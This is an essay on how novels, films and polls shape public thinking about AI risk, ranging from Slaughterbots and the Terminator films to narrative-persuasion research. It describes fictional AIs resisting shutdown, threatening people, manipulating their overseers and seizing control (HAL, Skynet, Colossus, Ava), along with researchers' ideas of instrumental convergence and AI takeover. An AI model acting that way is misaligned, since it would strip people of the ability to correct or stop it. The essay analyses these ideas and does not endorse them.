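# Using fiction to change how people think about AI

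## Why is an AI future hard to take seriously, and why turn to fiction?

Stories about artificial intelligence (AI) are older than the technology, and most are meant to entertain. Some novelists, filmmakers and AI researchers have also invented stories to get the public and governments to think about what advanced AI might do. They count on narrative persuasion, a change in a person's beliefs, attitudes or actions that comes from following a story.

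Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, turned to fiction after other ways of warning people had fallen short. In 2013 Russell began working on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention, and went on to press for a treaty to ban them. Russell (2022) recalls giving dozens of presentations, several of them at the United Nations, and leading a delegation of scientists to the White House. An open letter in 2015 gathered signatures from 4,667 AI researchers and nearly 27,000 other people. Even so, "we were failing to communicate our perception of the risks," Russell told Crowder (2017) in an interview for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. A very senior official at the US Defense Department had just reassured Russell that the department's experts saw no danger of autonomous weapons taking over the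 world like Skynet, the malevolent software of the *Terminator* films. Russell had been warning instead about small, cheap drones that an attacker could launch by the million.

So Russell wrote a one-page outline for a short film. A production company reworked it heavily, and the Future of Life Institute paid for the result, *Slaughterbots* (2017), which is less than eight minutes long. In the film, a chief executive on a stage shows off a tiny drone that can recognize a person's face and kill them. Unknown attackers then turn swarms of the drones on the US Congress and on university students. The film premiered at the UN weapons talks in Geneva and soon drew millions of views online. Many of Russell's colleagues in AI thought the sales pitch was real. But the Russian ambassador angrily asked, "Why are we discussing science fiction?" and said such weapons could not exist for another 25 or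 30 years. Earlier that year, a Turkish manufacturer had unveiled the Kargu, a drone that, according to a later UN report, autonomously hunted down retreating fighters in Libya in 2020.

### What a story might change, and in whom

Fiction here means a story whose author presents its events as invented. A scenario is a dated, step-by-step account of a possible future, offered as a forecast or a planning aid. The two overlap, since a scenario can have characters and a plot, but a scenario's author invites readers to compare its events with what has happened by the dates given.

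Many of these stories concern superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work. Living safely alongside such a system depends on alignment, the task of making an AI system pursue the aims its makers or users intend. Some researchers fear that developers will build superintelligence before they know how to align it, and consider this an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

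A story about any of this could change four things in a person. Attention is whether they think about the subject at all, and how high they rank it among their concerns. Belief is what they expect to happen, and how likely they think it is. Attitude is whether they welcome or dread the prospect, and what they would like done. Action is what they do, such as signing a petition, voting, changing career or ordering a policy review. One can easily change without the others. A viewer can leave the cinema frightened of robots but no more convinced that robots will revolt. *Slaughterbots* drew attention, and Russell noticed that stills from it gradually replaced pictures of Terminators in press coverage. But a treaty required governments to act, and in 2022 Russell said efforts to secure a ban were at a standstill, with the American and Russian governments arguing that a ban was unnecessary.

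The audience also matters. The general public influences policy through votes and campaigns, so an author has to reach many people. Among officials, one viewer may be enough. The novelist Max Harms begins an essay on the power of fiction with Ronald Reagan, who ordered a national security review after watching the 1983 film *WarGames*. It is harder to count the future AI researchers, often young, who will later build these systems or try to make them safe. Harms names several who credit a work of fiction with drawing them towards work on existential risk. These are self-reports, and Harms concedes that the same disposition might lead people both to like such books and to choose such work.

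### Why people dismiss the warnings

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) is the fullest attempt to explain why direct warnings about AI fail. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues write as campaigners who want the public to demand rules for AI. They argue that talk of extinction is a poor way to achieve this, and they offer three psychological reasons.

People avoid thinking about death. Trippenbach and colleagues draw on terror management theory, which dates to 1986 and holds that reminders of mortality make people defend their self-esteem and their existing view of the world. They also cite a 2024 study of advertising, in which reminders of death made people resist change, and research on how reluctant people are to discuss dying even with relatives they trust. They infer that a message as stark as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" attracts attention but then makes people defensive. This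 is plausible, but the paper cites no experiment that tested it with a warning about AI. The theory might even imply the opposite for some people, since someone who already distrusts technology companies could defend that view by embracing the warning.

People also misjudge exponential growth. In the story of the chessboard, a ruler agrees to put one grain on the first square, two on the second, four on the third, and so on. The 32nd square needs about two billion grains, which a rich ruler could find, but the 64th needs about nine quintillion. Experiments since 1975 have found that people guess far too low on problems of this kind, and work from 2021 found the same in highly educated people, even those who knew about the bias. Forecasts in which AI systems help to build better AI systems follow the same pattern, with little visible change for most of the story and then almost all of it at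 once, so a reader with ordinary intuitions finds the ending unreal. There is solid evidence that people would underrate compounding progress if it came, but this doesn't show that progress will compound, and a reader can doubt that it will without making this mistake.

The remaining reason is that people have nothing in their own lives to compare with an AI takeover. Trippenbach and colleagues call this the self-reference effect, and it is their weakest use of evidence. The two studies they cite, from 1977 and 1997, found that people remember information better when they have related it to themselves. They don't show that people reject what they cannot relate to themselves. *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, is also an awkward counterexample, because Trippenbach and colleagues count it as a success although none of its viewers had lived through such a war. They answer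 that many millions of people then alive had lived through the Second World War and its ruined cities. If that is right, a similar experience can stand in for the missing one, and much of a novelist's work is finding that similar experience.

The paper also reports a test in which 1,063 Americans compared 18 short messages about AI on October 20 and 21, 2025. There were three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time. Messages about jobs did best, and those about children also did well. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, though 18-to-24-year-olds placed it fourth of six.

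The result deserves some weight because it at least concerns AI, but the method only ranks messages. A message can come last and still persuade, and picking a sentence in an online survey is very different from writing to a politician. The message most like a story was a single line in the voice of someone whose AI therapist "made me doubt what's even real anymore". It did so badly that it pulled down the average for its whole theme. One sentence gives a reader no time to become absorbed, so this is hardly a fair test of fiction, but it does suggest that a personal voice doesn't guarantee success.

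### The trouble with sounding like science fiction

Warnings about AI remind people of film franchises in a way that warnings about climate or disease usually do not. The Russian ambassador dismissed one simply by calling it "science fiction". Trippenbach and colleagues think films such as *The Matrix* and *Ex Machina* have given the public a way to picture loss of control, but have also made it seem a matter for superhero villains. It may be impossible to stop people associating AI with science fiction. Finn (2026), in *The Science Fictional Politics of Governing Artificial Intelligence*, observes that AI "has always been a science fictional idea", partly because its builders are trying to make something that nobody really understands in humans.

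Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for decades that superintelligence would kill everyone, accepts that this sounds like science fiction. The reply, as set out in the Listener, a New Zealand magazine, is that the present day would sound like science fiction to an ancestor from 200 years ago, so a future shaped by something much faster than human thought should sound stranger still. This answers anyone who treats strangeness as proof that a forecast is false, but it gives no reason to believe this forecast over other strange ones, plenty of which have been wrong. Philip Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, regards the destruction of humanity by AI as a story that the AI industry has imposed on everyone else. If Ball is right, it is sensible to shrug at the story.

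Officials and scientists have often assumed that the public believes science fiction films uncritically rather than dismissing them. In *Questioning the sci-fi alibi*, the media researcher Jenny Kitzinger (2010) examined this assumption through interviews with scientists and policymakers, official documents and press reports, mostly from debates over new biotechnology. She repeatedly found scientists and policymakers blaming "science fiction-induced fears" for public resistance, on thin evidence. She calls this habit the "sci-fi alibi". It lets officials treat a worry as irrational and emotional without answering it, and it leaves scientists as the only people with a respectable view of the future.

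Her argument builds on *Science fiction fears?* (Hughes and Kitzinger, 2008), a study of 20 discussion groups in England and Wales in which 133 participants talked about genetically modified (GM) crops, stem cell research and nanotechnology. The participants named more than 40 books and films. Yet they worried least about nanotechnology, which many of them knew mainly or only from fiction, and most about GM crops, for which they could hardly think of any fiction. When someone brought up killer plants, another participant answered that the frightening part was the profits and power of the multinational that owned the seed. Others joked about "Frankenfoods" to make opponents of GM crops look silly. People who did take a fictional warning seriously backed it up with historical examples such as thalidomide, mad cow disease and the nuclear bomb.

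One group fitted the officials' stereotype. Its members had never heard of stem cell research, got their picture of cloning entirely from films, and were unsure whether one of those films was a true story. "All we're getting is all these cloning films," one member complained, and asked scientists to do better.

That group is also the best starting point for the opposing case. People who know nothing else about a technology get their ideas about it from fiction, and nobody has any experience of superintelligence. The comforting result about nanotechnology also doesn't transfer neatly to AI, because the fiction people remembered about nanotechnology was often cheerful, with miniature submarines and healing robots, whereas popular Western films about AI lean heavily towards revolt and ruin. Many scholars hold that such portrayals strongly and directly affect public opinion, but Hughes and Kitzinger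 complained that earlier writing of this sort analyzed the films and never consulted an audience.

For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 students in Budapest, none of them in technical fields, half in 2021–22 and half in 2024–25. They asked each student to imagine a very bad future with AI and a very good one, however unlikely, and asked separately what the student really expected. The students imagined bad futures easily and in detail, often using *Terminator* or *The Matrix* as shorthand. Their good futures were brief and vague, such as better healthcare, better schools and more security. Few students treated the films as predictions, but many thought milder versions of the same problems could be real. So films may do little to change whether people believe in a robot uprising, while supplying nearly all the images they use to think about AI and leaving them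 vaguely uneasy. A sample of 60 students in one city can't establish how common this is, but the study separates what people can imagine from what they expect, which most polls don't do.

### How worried people already are

Trippenbach and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that they saw no strong evidence of growing public concern about existential risk. That now looks out of date, at least in the United States. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30 after a run of warnings about rogue AI agents, found that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival (38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned). Earlier polls put concern about loss of control at around 60%, but they asked different questions and some covered other countries, so the size of any rise is uncertain.

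Attitudes to AI in general are also negative. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five US surveys that recruited respondents at random, and negative answers outnumbered positive ones in all five. In the Pew Research Center's June 2026 survey, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI and 9% were more excited than concerned. In 2021, the concerned outnumbered the excited by about two to one. Pew found little difference between the parties, with 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans more concerned than excited, but the gap was wider when the question was worded more harshly. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.

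*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) reported that 64% want the companies to go slower. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development, and 30% would halt work on powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that the public would slow AI down but not stop it, and that people were hopeful about science and anxious about jobs.

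A writer who sets out in late 2026 to make Americans uneasy about AI is therefore mostly too late. Americans' beliefs about AI are less settled than their attitudes. "Concerned that AI could threaten human survival" may mean anything from expecting catastrophe to not wanting to rule it out. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported a September poll in which about two-thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk. That is nearer to a belief, but it doesn't show how respondents thought the disaster would come about. The public and alignment researchers differ on that point. When Quinnipiac asked people which concerned them more, 52% chose humans using AI to do harm and 33% chose autonomous AI agents.

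AI also gets less public attention than many other problems. A five-country survey from June 2025, which Trippenbach and colleagues draw on, found that people ranked AI below war, climate change, unemployment and other problems. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) found that the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran were voters' top priorities before the US midterm elections of November 2026. Voters can be very concerned about AI and still base their vote on another issue, such as grocery prices.

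### What fiction offers that a paper does not

Writers who have switched to fiction tend to begin by saying they want to reach more people. Walson Lee (2025), in *From AI Developer to Novelist*, an announcement of a first novel, says that technical papers on AI safety "weren't reaching the people who need to understand what's coming." Harms explains more fully why a story might get further. People will read 300 pages of a thriller in a weekend, but most never read 300 consecutive pages of dry non-fiction, so a novelist can hold their attention long enough for an unfamiliar idea to sink in. Readers are also less defensive, because they don't feel obliged to refute a character as they would an essayist. Finally, an author can stipulate a disputed fact. Experts disagree over whether some present AI systems seek power or merely play the part, but a novel can make it a premise that the system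 seeks power, which lets the reader consider what happens next.

Harms presents these as reasons to expect an effect, and admits that nearly all of them would work just as well for a falsehood. They also address some obstacles better than others. A plot with dates can show a reader a compounding process one step at a time, and a character with a job and a child gives the reader a personal point of reference that an extinction statistic lacks. It is less clear that fiction gets around the fear of death, since a novel about the end of humanity is full of death, although audiences do pay to watch disaster films.

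The online essay *ai fables* makes a different case, one more about the subject than the reader. People are used to modeling other people, so they tend to picture an AI as a kind of person. A reader can agree with a paper that says an AI system may have an alien psychology and still picture a person. A story can set human characters against such a mind and show the reader's expectations about it to be wrong. The essay is concerned with AI researchers, including those who work to make the systems more capable, as well as the wider public.

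## What have novels and films told the public about AI?

Most stories about intelligent machines portray the machine as a kind of person, and they did so long before computers existed. The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, a 2018 review that Britain's science academy produced with a Cambridge research center, begins with the *Iliad*, in which the god Hephaestus has golden servants with minds and voices. It then discusses the bronze head that the medieval scholar Roger Bacon supposedly built, which could answer any question and came to a bad end. The best-known plot, in which machines rise up against their makers, took its modern form in a 1920 play.

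### Workers, servants and a ship's computer

Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* gave other languages the word "robot", which comes from the Czech for forced labor and is now much better known than the play. Čapek's robots are cheap artificial workers made from something like flesh rather than metal. At first they want nothing, which is why employers buy so many of them. A woman who pities them persuades one of the company's scientists to make them more human, which leads them to resent their masters. They kill everyone except one builder, whom they spare because he works with his hands. One robot explains that they learned from human history to kill and to rule. Theaters in New York and London staged the play within three years of its premiere.

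Isaac Asimov, who began writing about robots around 1940, was tired of this plot and called the expectation behind it the "Frankenstein complex". Asimov's robots want to serve, because three laws are built into them. A robot must not injure a human or, through inaction, let one come to harm. It must obey orders unless they conflict with the first law, and it must protect itself unless that conflicts with either of the first two. The stories are mostly about how the laws go wrong anyway. In "Runaround" (1942), a robot on Mercury gets a casual order to fetch selenium from a dangerous spot. Its drive to obey and its drive to protect itself cancel out, so it runs in circles while the men who need the selenium run out of time. In "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), machines that manage the world economy quietly arrange for their opponents to lose their jobs, because they have worked out that humanity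 would come to harm without the machines.

People tend to remember Asimov's laws of robotics as a solution. In Slow Boring's *The case for Terminator analogies*, the journalist Matthew Yglesias relays the usual objection from AI safety researchers. If a machine strictly followed the rule against allowing harm through inaction, it would have to interfere constantly to prevent even the smallest risk of slight harm. If it took the rule loosely, its behavior would depend on human judgment about when the rule applies, which the law doesn't spell out. Asimov seems to have known this, since his stories depend on it. The 2004 film *I, Robot* brought the same point to a much bigger audience, with a central computer that concludes from the laws that it must take control of humanity for people's own good.

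HAL 9000, the computer that runs a spaceship in Stanley Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), has little more than a red camera eye and a calm voice. HAL wants to complete the mission, and when two astronauts discuss switching it off, it reads their lips and starts killing the crew. Coyle and Bahr's guide to AI on screen, *AI might be watching you, but here are some ways you can* (2026), describes the killings as malicious. The pseudonymous blogger skluug reads them as a means to an end. The film supports this reading, because HAL tells the surviving astronaut that the mission is too important to let him jeopardize it.

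According to KQED's *‘Open the Pod Bay Door, HAL’*, HAL "made an impression on the public where scientists had not." Part of the reason may be how Kubrick filmed the deaths, which will have left many viewers feeling sorrier for the computer than for the crew. A critic in The New World points out that the sleeping crew die as flat lines on a medical display, while HAL pleads for its life and sings as its mind fails.

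### Colossus and Skynet

Two stories about American defense computers begin almost identically but give very different explanations of what goes wrong. The less famous is D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), which became the film *Colossus: The Forbin Project* in 1970. *Dark Side of All-Powerful AI Predicted in 1966 Science Fiction Novel* (Savino, 2023) calls the book a bestseller and the film a hit. *‘I’m sorry, Dave’* (Arnell) calls the film "something of a hidden gem", which suggests few people know it now.

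The US government builds Colossus to protect the country from foreign enemies and makes sure nobody can interfere with it. Soon after starting up, Colossus prints an unprompted message that another such machine exists. The Soviet Union has built Guardian for the same purpose. The two computers start to communicate, and when officials cut the link, Colossus threatens to launch a missile unless they restore it within minutes. The machines then merge, order killings when people defy them, and keep Charles Forbin, the scientist who designed Colossus, under constant surveillance.

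Every step Colossus takes serves its original assignment, which is to prevent an attack. The most likely attack would come from Soviet missiles, so an alliance with the computer that controls them removes most of the danger. People on both sides could still start a war or disconnect the machines, so Colossus has to control them as well. It can do all this without hating anyone or acquiring a purpose that its designers never gave it. According to Savino, the machines' ultimate goal "isn't evil" but their means are horrible.

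James Cameron's *The Terminator* (1984) also puts a military network, Skynet, in charge of American defenses. A soldier from the future explains that Skynet "saw all people as a threat" and decided in a microsecond to exterminate them. In *Terminator 2* (1991), Skynet learns at a geometric rate and becomes self-aware at 2:14 a.m. on August 29, 1997. When its operators panic and try to shut it down, Skynet fires missiles at Russia, knowing that the Russian counterattack will kill its enemies at home.

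Skynet thus acts out of something like fear, and it is hostile to the whole human species. The films never explain why it wants to survive. Yglesias supposes that Skynet had an instruction to eliminate threats and decided that all humans were one, which would make it much more like Colossus. The dialogue in the first film allows this reading. In the sequel, though, the disaster begins when Skynet becomes self-aware. A viewer can trace the disaster in *Colossus* to an instruction that a person wrote, but someone who has seen *Terminator 2* could easily conclude that computers are safe until they become self-aware.

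Alignment researchers mostly worry about something closer to Colossus. Instrumental convergence is the idea that systems with very different final goals would have reason to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as gaining resources and avoiding shutdown. A machine could resist shutdown for this reason without being conscious or afraid.

Skynet nonetheless became the standard example, because far more people have seen the *Terminator* films. *Terminator 2* took about $520 million at the box office. Reason (2024) counted six films and a television series in the franchise, and described AI as having "long been synonymous with Skynet" for people who know pop culture. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Yang and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2016 CBS News poll in which only 19% of respondents had seen none of several AI films, including *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*.

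### Machines to live with

In *Her* (2013), a lonely man named Theodore buys an operating system called Samantha to sort his email and falls in love with it. Samantha wants to learn and experience more, and does both much faster than Theodore can. Theodore later learns that Samantha is also in love with hundreds of other people, and it eventually leaves with the other operating systems for somewhere humans cannot follow. The danger in the film is that people will come to depend on a companion that outgrows them, not that AI will kill them.

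In *Ex Machina*, which reached most cinemas in 2015, a technology tycoon called Nathan invites Caleb, a young programmer, to judge whether a robot called Ava is conscious. Ava, who wants to get out of the house, flirts with Caleb, persuades him to help, kills Nathan, and leaves Caleb locked inside. The Royal Society review objects that the film leaves the verdict on a female robot's intelligence to a man Nathan chose because he would find Ava attractive, and a reviewer in The Conversation complains that the film builds on stereotypes about AI. Both complaints are fair, but the film also shows that an examiner learns very little from a machine that knows what he wants to see, which is a good idea about testing.

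Neither film earned even a tenth as much as *Terminator 2*. *Her* may have mattered more than the size of its audience suggests. Siegler (2026), in *Tech CEOs*, calls it "a key movie of reference for the AI movement", but reads it as a warning about cold, technological relationships.

Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, which began with *Consider Phlebas* (1987), give the fullest hopeful picture of AI. Vast AIs called Minds run a civilization with no poverty or compulsory work, and they look after its humans because they are fond of them. According to the Royal Society review, the series is the most sustained fictional treatment of government by benevolent AI. Banks also gives readers reasons to be uneasy. The main character of *Consider Phlebas* fights for the Culture's enemies because he can't stand the idea of machines in charge, and a reader can finish the series unsure whether the humans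 are citizens or pets. Most of the plots follow the Culture's agents as they meddle in rougher societies at its edges, because little goes wrong inside the Culture itself. The books are well known among science fiction readers, but their audience is far smaller than that of a *Terminator* film.

### What studies of AI stories have found

A handful of famous works could easily be unrepresentative. *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019), by Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal of Cambridge, surveys 300 fictional and non-fictional works and groups its findings into four hopes, each with a corresponding fear.

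| Hope | Matching fear |
|---|---|
| Immortality: people live much longer | Inhumanity: people lose their identity |
| Ease: nobody has to work | Obsolescence: nobody needs human workers |
| Gratification: AI satisfies every desire | Alienation: people stop needing each other |
| Dominance: AI gives its owners power over others | Uprising: AI turns on its owners |

Whether humans keep control of the machines decides which half of a pair a story ends in. *R.U.R.* begins with ease and ends in an uprising. *Colossus* and *The Terminator* begin with dominance, and *Her* goes from gratification to alienation. The scheme fits these works well, but a good fit is to be expected with categories this broad.

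The Royal Society review draws on four workshops held in Cambridge and London between May 2017 and May 2018, attended by more than 150 people, including AI scientists, literary scholars, journalists and politicians. It summarizes what they said and doesn't claim to be a systematic survey of the research. Participants at one workshop heard an analysis of a collection of more than 100,000 film subtitles, in which control, or the loss of it, was a recurring theme in films about AI. This supports Cave and Dihal, because it doesn't depend on which 300 works they picked.

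The review describes popular Western portrayals as either exaggeratedly optimistic or melodramatically pessimistic. It explains these extremes mostly by storytelling rather than technology. Stories need conflict, and a perfect world is dull. Studios also prefer to back films that resemble earlier hits. Lana Wachowski, who co-directed *The Matrix*, said, "The system abhors originality." A writer in *Senses of Cinema* argues that recent science fiction films often replace the happy ending with a bleak one, such as the android's victory over the last human in *Alien: Covenant* (2017).

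Filmmakers also have practical reasons to give AI a human body. A film needs actors, and audiences sympathize easily with a robot played by a human. This habit may have affected what people think AI is. Cave, Coughlan and Dihal surveyed 1,078 people in the UK for *Scary Robots*, and a quarter of those who described AI in their own words mentioned robots.

These portrayals aren't inevitable. According to the Royal Society review, the best-known intelligent machine in Japan is Doraemon, a podgy blue robot cat, and fictional robots there are more often friends or tools. Doraemon also has a body, so the difference is in the machine's character. The review treats this comparison as a subject for further research, and it can't show whether friendly fictional robots make people friendlier to real ones.

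### How the films' dangers compare with the researchers'

Researchers disagree about the dangers of AI, so the films can't be judged by a single standard. Participants in the Royal Society workshops mostly worried that killer robots distract from problems that already exist, such as biased decisions, loss of privacy and fragile digital infrastructure. By that standard, nearly every famous AI film is about the wrong danger. The existing problems are harder to turn into a gripping story.

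Novels and films have a mixed record by the standards of people who worry about superintelligence. The films are weakest at depicting intelligence itself. In the *Terminator* films, humans and machines fight a roughly fair war, and the machines never do anything very clever. Skluug suspects this is because there would be no film if the humans stood no chance. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, told *Empire* that "all AI movies get it really, really wrong", since they are made by humans for humans.

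Novels and films do better on politics. Yglesias thinks little of *Terminator 3* (2003) overall but praises it for showing that the heroes of the previous film only delayed Skynet by destroying the research behind it. Rival armies keep building such systems because they fear falling behind each other. Jones had described the same problem in *Colossus*, where the Soviet machine appears almost as soon as the American one.

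The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has described two ways AI could end in catastrophe. In the slow version, society hands more and more decisions to systems that pursue easily measured substitutes for what people want, until nobody can change course. In the violent version, which he has said "really is more like Terminator", systems that seek influence, including control of armies, take over during a breakdown. Stories have depicted the slow version too, though people in this debate seldom mention them. In E. M. Forster's story *The Machine Stops* (1909), humanity depends on and worships a global machine, which then fails. In Pixar's *WALL-E* (2008), people on a cruise ship in space lounge in front of screens while computers do their thinking, and the autopilot refuses to give up control. *WALL-E*, a children's film, has probably shown this danger to more people than any essay on alignment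 has.

### Is AI risk like *The Terminator*?

For years, journalists illustrated articles about AI risk with the Terminator's red-eyed metal skeleton, and the people they were writing about hated it. "Every article that came out about our work had a Terminator in it," Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that paid for *Slaughterbots*, recalls in Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI*. She complains that this makes people imagine a machine with a "Machiavellian soul", whereas real AI systems have no malevolence. Yudkowsky made much the same complaint in a 2018 interview with the writer Sam Harris, and said that nobody sensible thinks computers will spontaneously start wanting to harm people.

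Kelsey Piper, a journalist who covers AI risk, was more worried about ridicule. When Yglesias asked on a podcast in 2021 whether the danger was like *Terminator 2*, Piper answered that science fiction had damaged work on AI risk. People who think the concern is about a time traveler and robots that hate humanity will find it ridiculous. The Defense Department official who answered Russell by ruling out Skynet is a good example.

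While some critics think the films make a real danger look silly, AI researchers who consider the fears unfounded object that the films make the danger seem real. Yglesias cites a BBC article that compares *The Terminator* to *Jaws*, which gave people a mistaken idea of sharks, and quotes Edward Grefenstette, then at Facebook, saying of all-powerful AI that "that's not going to happen." The films could have both effects, but only on different viewers.

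Skluug answered the worried group in *AI Risk is like Terminator; Stop Saying it's Not* (2022). Skluug argues that the case for concern needs only two claims, that people may eventually build AI more powerful than themselves and that it may not share their goals, and that the films have the same premise. Skluug uses the dialogue to show that Skynet attacks because humans threaten it, and suggests that people who remember a hate-filled machine may be thinking of *The Matrix*. Skluug accepts that the time travel is absurd and that the films hardly portray superintelligence, but says this makes the real risk "worse than Terminator" rather than unlike it.

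Skluug also thinks the denials are dishonest, because people's real motive for making them is to avoid sounding crazy. They are also shortsighted, in Skluug's view, because someone who says the danger is nothing like *The Terminator* and then describes machines exterminating humanity will leave listeners confused or suspicious.

Yglesias took skluug's side a few weeks later. He argued that hardly anyone will read *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book, but many people like talking about films. He would cheerfully answer yes to "Like the Terminator?" and then explain that the worry is about Skynet's decision to attack, which happens offscreen, and not about androids with shotguns. Cameron makes a simpler claim for the films. Coyle and Bahr quote him as saying, "I warned you guys in 1984 and you didn't listen."

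Skluug is right about the script and has a good point about honesty, but public understanding depends on what people took away from the films. The films did give people the basic idea early, though many seem to have added the malice themselves. Yglesias concedes that most people remember Arnold Schwarzenegger getting into fights. Dylan Matthews, who argued in Vox that an AI disaster *won't* look like *The Terminator*, wrongly described the plot as one in which humans deliberately build Skynet to slaughter people. Scientific American's *Ghost in the Sell* (2017) referred to Skynet's "sadistic self-preservation tactics", although nothing in the dialogue that skluug and Yglesias quote suggests that Skynet enjoys hurting people.

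Yglesias also argues that worried researchers should embrace the films if complacent ones find them annoying. This argument is weak because it shows at most that the films frighten people. The comparison may well help persuade someone who has never thought about AI risk, but put off an engineer or official who is looking for a reason to stop listening. Neither Yglesias nor skluug offers evidence about audiences, and Yglesias says he isn't sure that public awareness matters much.

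### Proposals for better stories

People concerned about AI have proposed countering unrealistic films with fiction that presents the main threats accurately enough to convince a large audience that they are serious. These threats include a misaligned superintelligence and a dictatorship that AI makes permanent. The EA Forum's *Existential risk fiction*, an index of posts on a forum for people who try to do good effectively, includes Haydn Belfield's April 2022 list of 13 ideas for new films and shows. It also lists many stories by forum members about AI takeover.

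The proposal has obvious difficulties. Few films become hits, and realism makes the odds worse because it rules out things that audiences enjoy. A machine much cleverer than everyone else should win quickly and perhaps invisibly, which leaves very little plot for a full-length film. The proposal would also take a lot of money and time that could go into research.

Yglesias would settle for less accuracy. He would like to see a big film of Asimov's *The Caves of Steel* (1954), a detective story with a robot partner, precisely because the Three Laws don't work. If the film did well, journalists would write articles explaining why the laws fail, and some of the audience would read them. This is easier than it sounds because the film would have to be good but not accurate, though the plan relies on the articles reaching people who saw the film.

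The Future of Life Institute has supported hopeful stories about AI. Its Worldbuilding Competition asked teams to imagine futures with friendly AI, and entrants imagined a central AI that distributes goods fairly and AI programs that argue for peace. The institute also backed the Blue Sky Scriptwriting Contest, first held in 2022, for television scripts about fair uses of AI. The winning script is set in a town where AI serves all the residents equally, and the story starts with the first murder in a generation.

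### The films of 2025 and 2026

Films still use the old plots. The *Mission: Impossible* films of 2023 and 2025 are about a rogue AI called the Entity. In *M3GAN 2.0* and *Tron: Ares*, both from 2025, a dangerous machine changes sides and protects people, much as Schwarzenegger's character did in *Terminator 2*. The Guardian's *Mind the Glitch* (2025) hoped for something fresher from Gore Verbinski's *Good Luck, Have Fun, Don't Die*, whose trailer promised no more "ponderous" parables about robot souls. The film is livelier, but its premise is familiar from Cameron's *Terminator* films: a man from the future recruits the customers of a diner to stop an AI apocalypse.

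A bigger change came in the fall of 2026, when four films about technology leaders arrived almost together. *The Social Reckoning* is a drama about Mark Zuckerberg and Facebook, and *Musk* is a nearly four-hour documentary. *You Can See Everything* is a strange, semi-documentary film about Elizabeth Holmes, who went to prison for fraud. *Artificial*, a drama about Sam Altman's rise at OpenAI, played at the New York Film Festival before a Christmas release. Siegler describes the films as "searching for Dr. Frankenstein, not his monster". The A.V. Club's *Hollywood's finally ready to show the true face of tech villains* contrasts them with earlier films that showed founders such as Steve Jobs as brilliant and basically benevolent.

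Nathan in *Ex Machina* was an early version of this villain, but he was invented. Zeitchik (2026), in *How ‘You Can See Everything’ Exacts Hollywood’s Revenge on Big Tech*, suspects a personal motive, since the people making these films have spent years hearing that AI will take their jobs. Chow (2026), in *How Movies About Tech Turned Dystopian*, says the films could damage the tech industry's AI ambitions or backfire on Hollywood.

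The new villains match what Americans already feared. The Quinnipiac poll, in which human misuse worried more people than autonomous agents did, came out before *The Social Reckoning* and *Musk* opened, so these films can't have caused that worry, though they may reinforce it. Someone can leave the cinema furious with a chief executive and still assume that the technology would be safe if better people controlled it. *Colossus* called that assumption into question in 1966, because Forbin meant well and his machine did what he had built it to do.

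## How can an invented story change what a reader believes?

A novel about a runaway AI is invented, so it contains no evidence that real systems could run away. Harms and other writers still expect such novels to change readers' beliefs. Psychologists have been testing this idea since the early 1990s, mostly with stories about crime, health and student life, and they have several explanations for how the change might happen.

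### Getting lost in a story

The best-known explanation is transportation, a state in which a story absorbs a reader's attention, feelings and mental imagery. In *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, Green and Brock (2000) proposed that an absorbed reader temporarily loses touch with real-world facts and is slightly changed afterward. Their explanation would be wrong if absorbed readers ended up no closer to a story's view than bored readers, or if disrupting readers' absorption made no difference to what they believed afterward.

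Green and Brock's main story was "Murder at the Mall", nine pages adapted from a true account in Sherwin Nuland's bestseller *How We Die*. A college student takes her little sister Katie to a shopping mall, where a psychiatric patient stabs Katie to death. A reader could easily conclude that malls are dangerous and that psychiatric patients need closer supervision, though the story never states either. Green and Brock asked students about these beliefs and broader ones, such as whether the world is just.

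To measure absorption, they had readers rate 15 statements from 1 to 7, including "I was mentally involved in the narrative while reading it." They reversed the scores for statements about a wandering mind, and the total could range from 15 to 105. As a check, they also wrote a version in which a clown blowing bubbles makes Katie giggle and nobody dies. The average score was 74 for the murder story and 62 for the clown version.

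In the first three experiments, with 440 students in all, the more absorbed half gave answers more consistent with the story. The differences were modest. On a 120-point index of support for restricting psychiatric patients, the two halves were about eight points apart in the first experiment and about three in each of the next two. The students' beliefs could also have affected their absorption, if people who already fear violent strangers become more absorbed in a story about one. Green and Brock tested this with another 50 students, whose beliefs they had recorded weeks earlier, and found that those beliefs didn't predict absorption.

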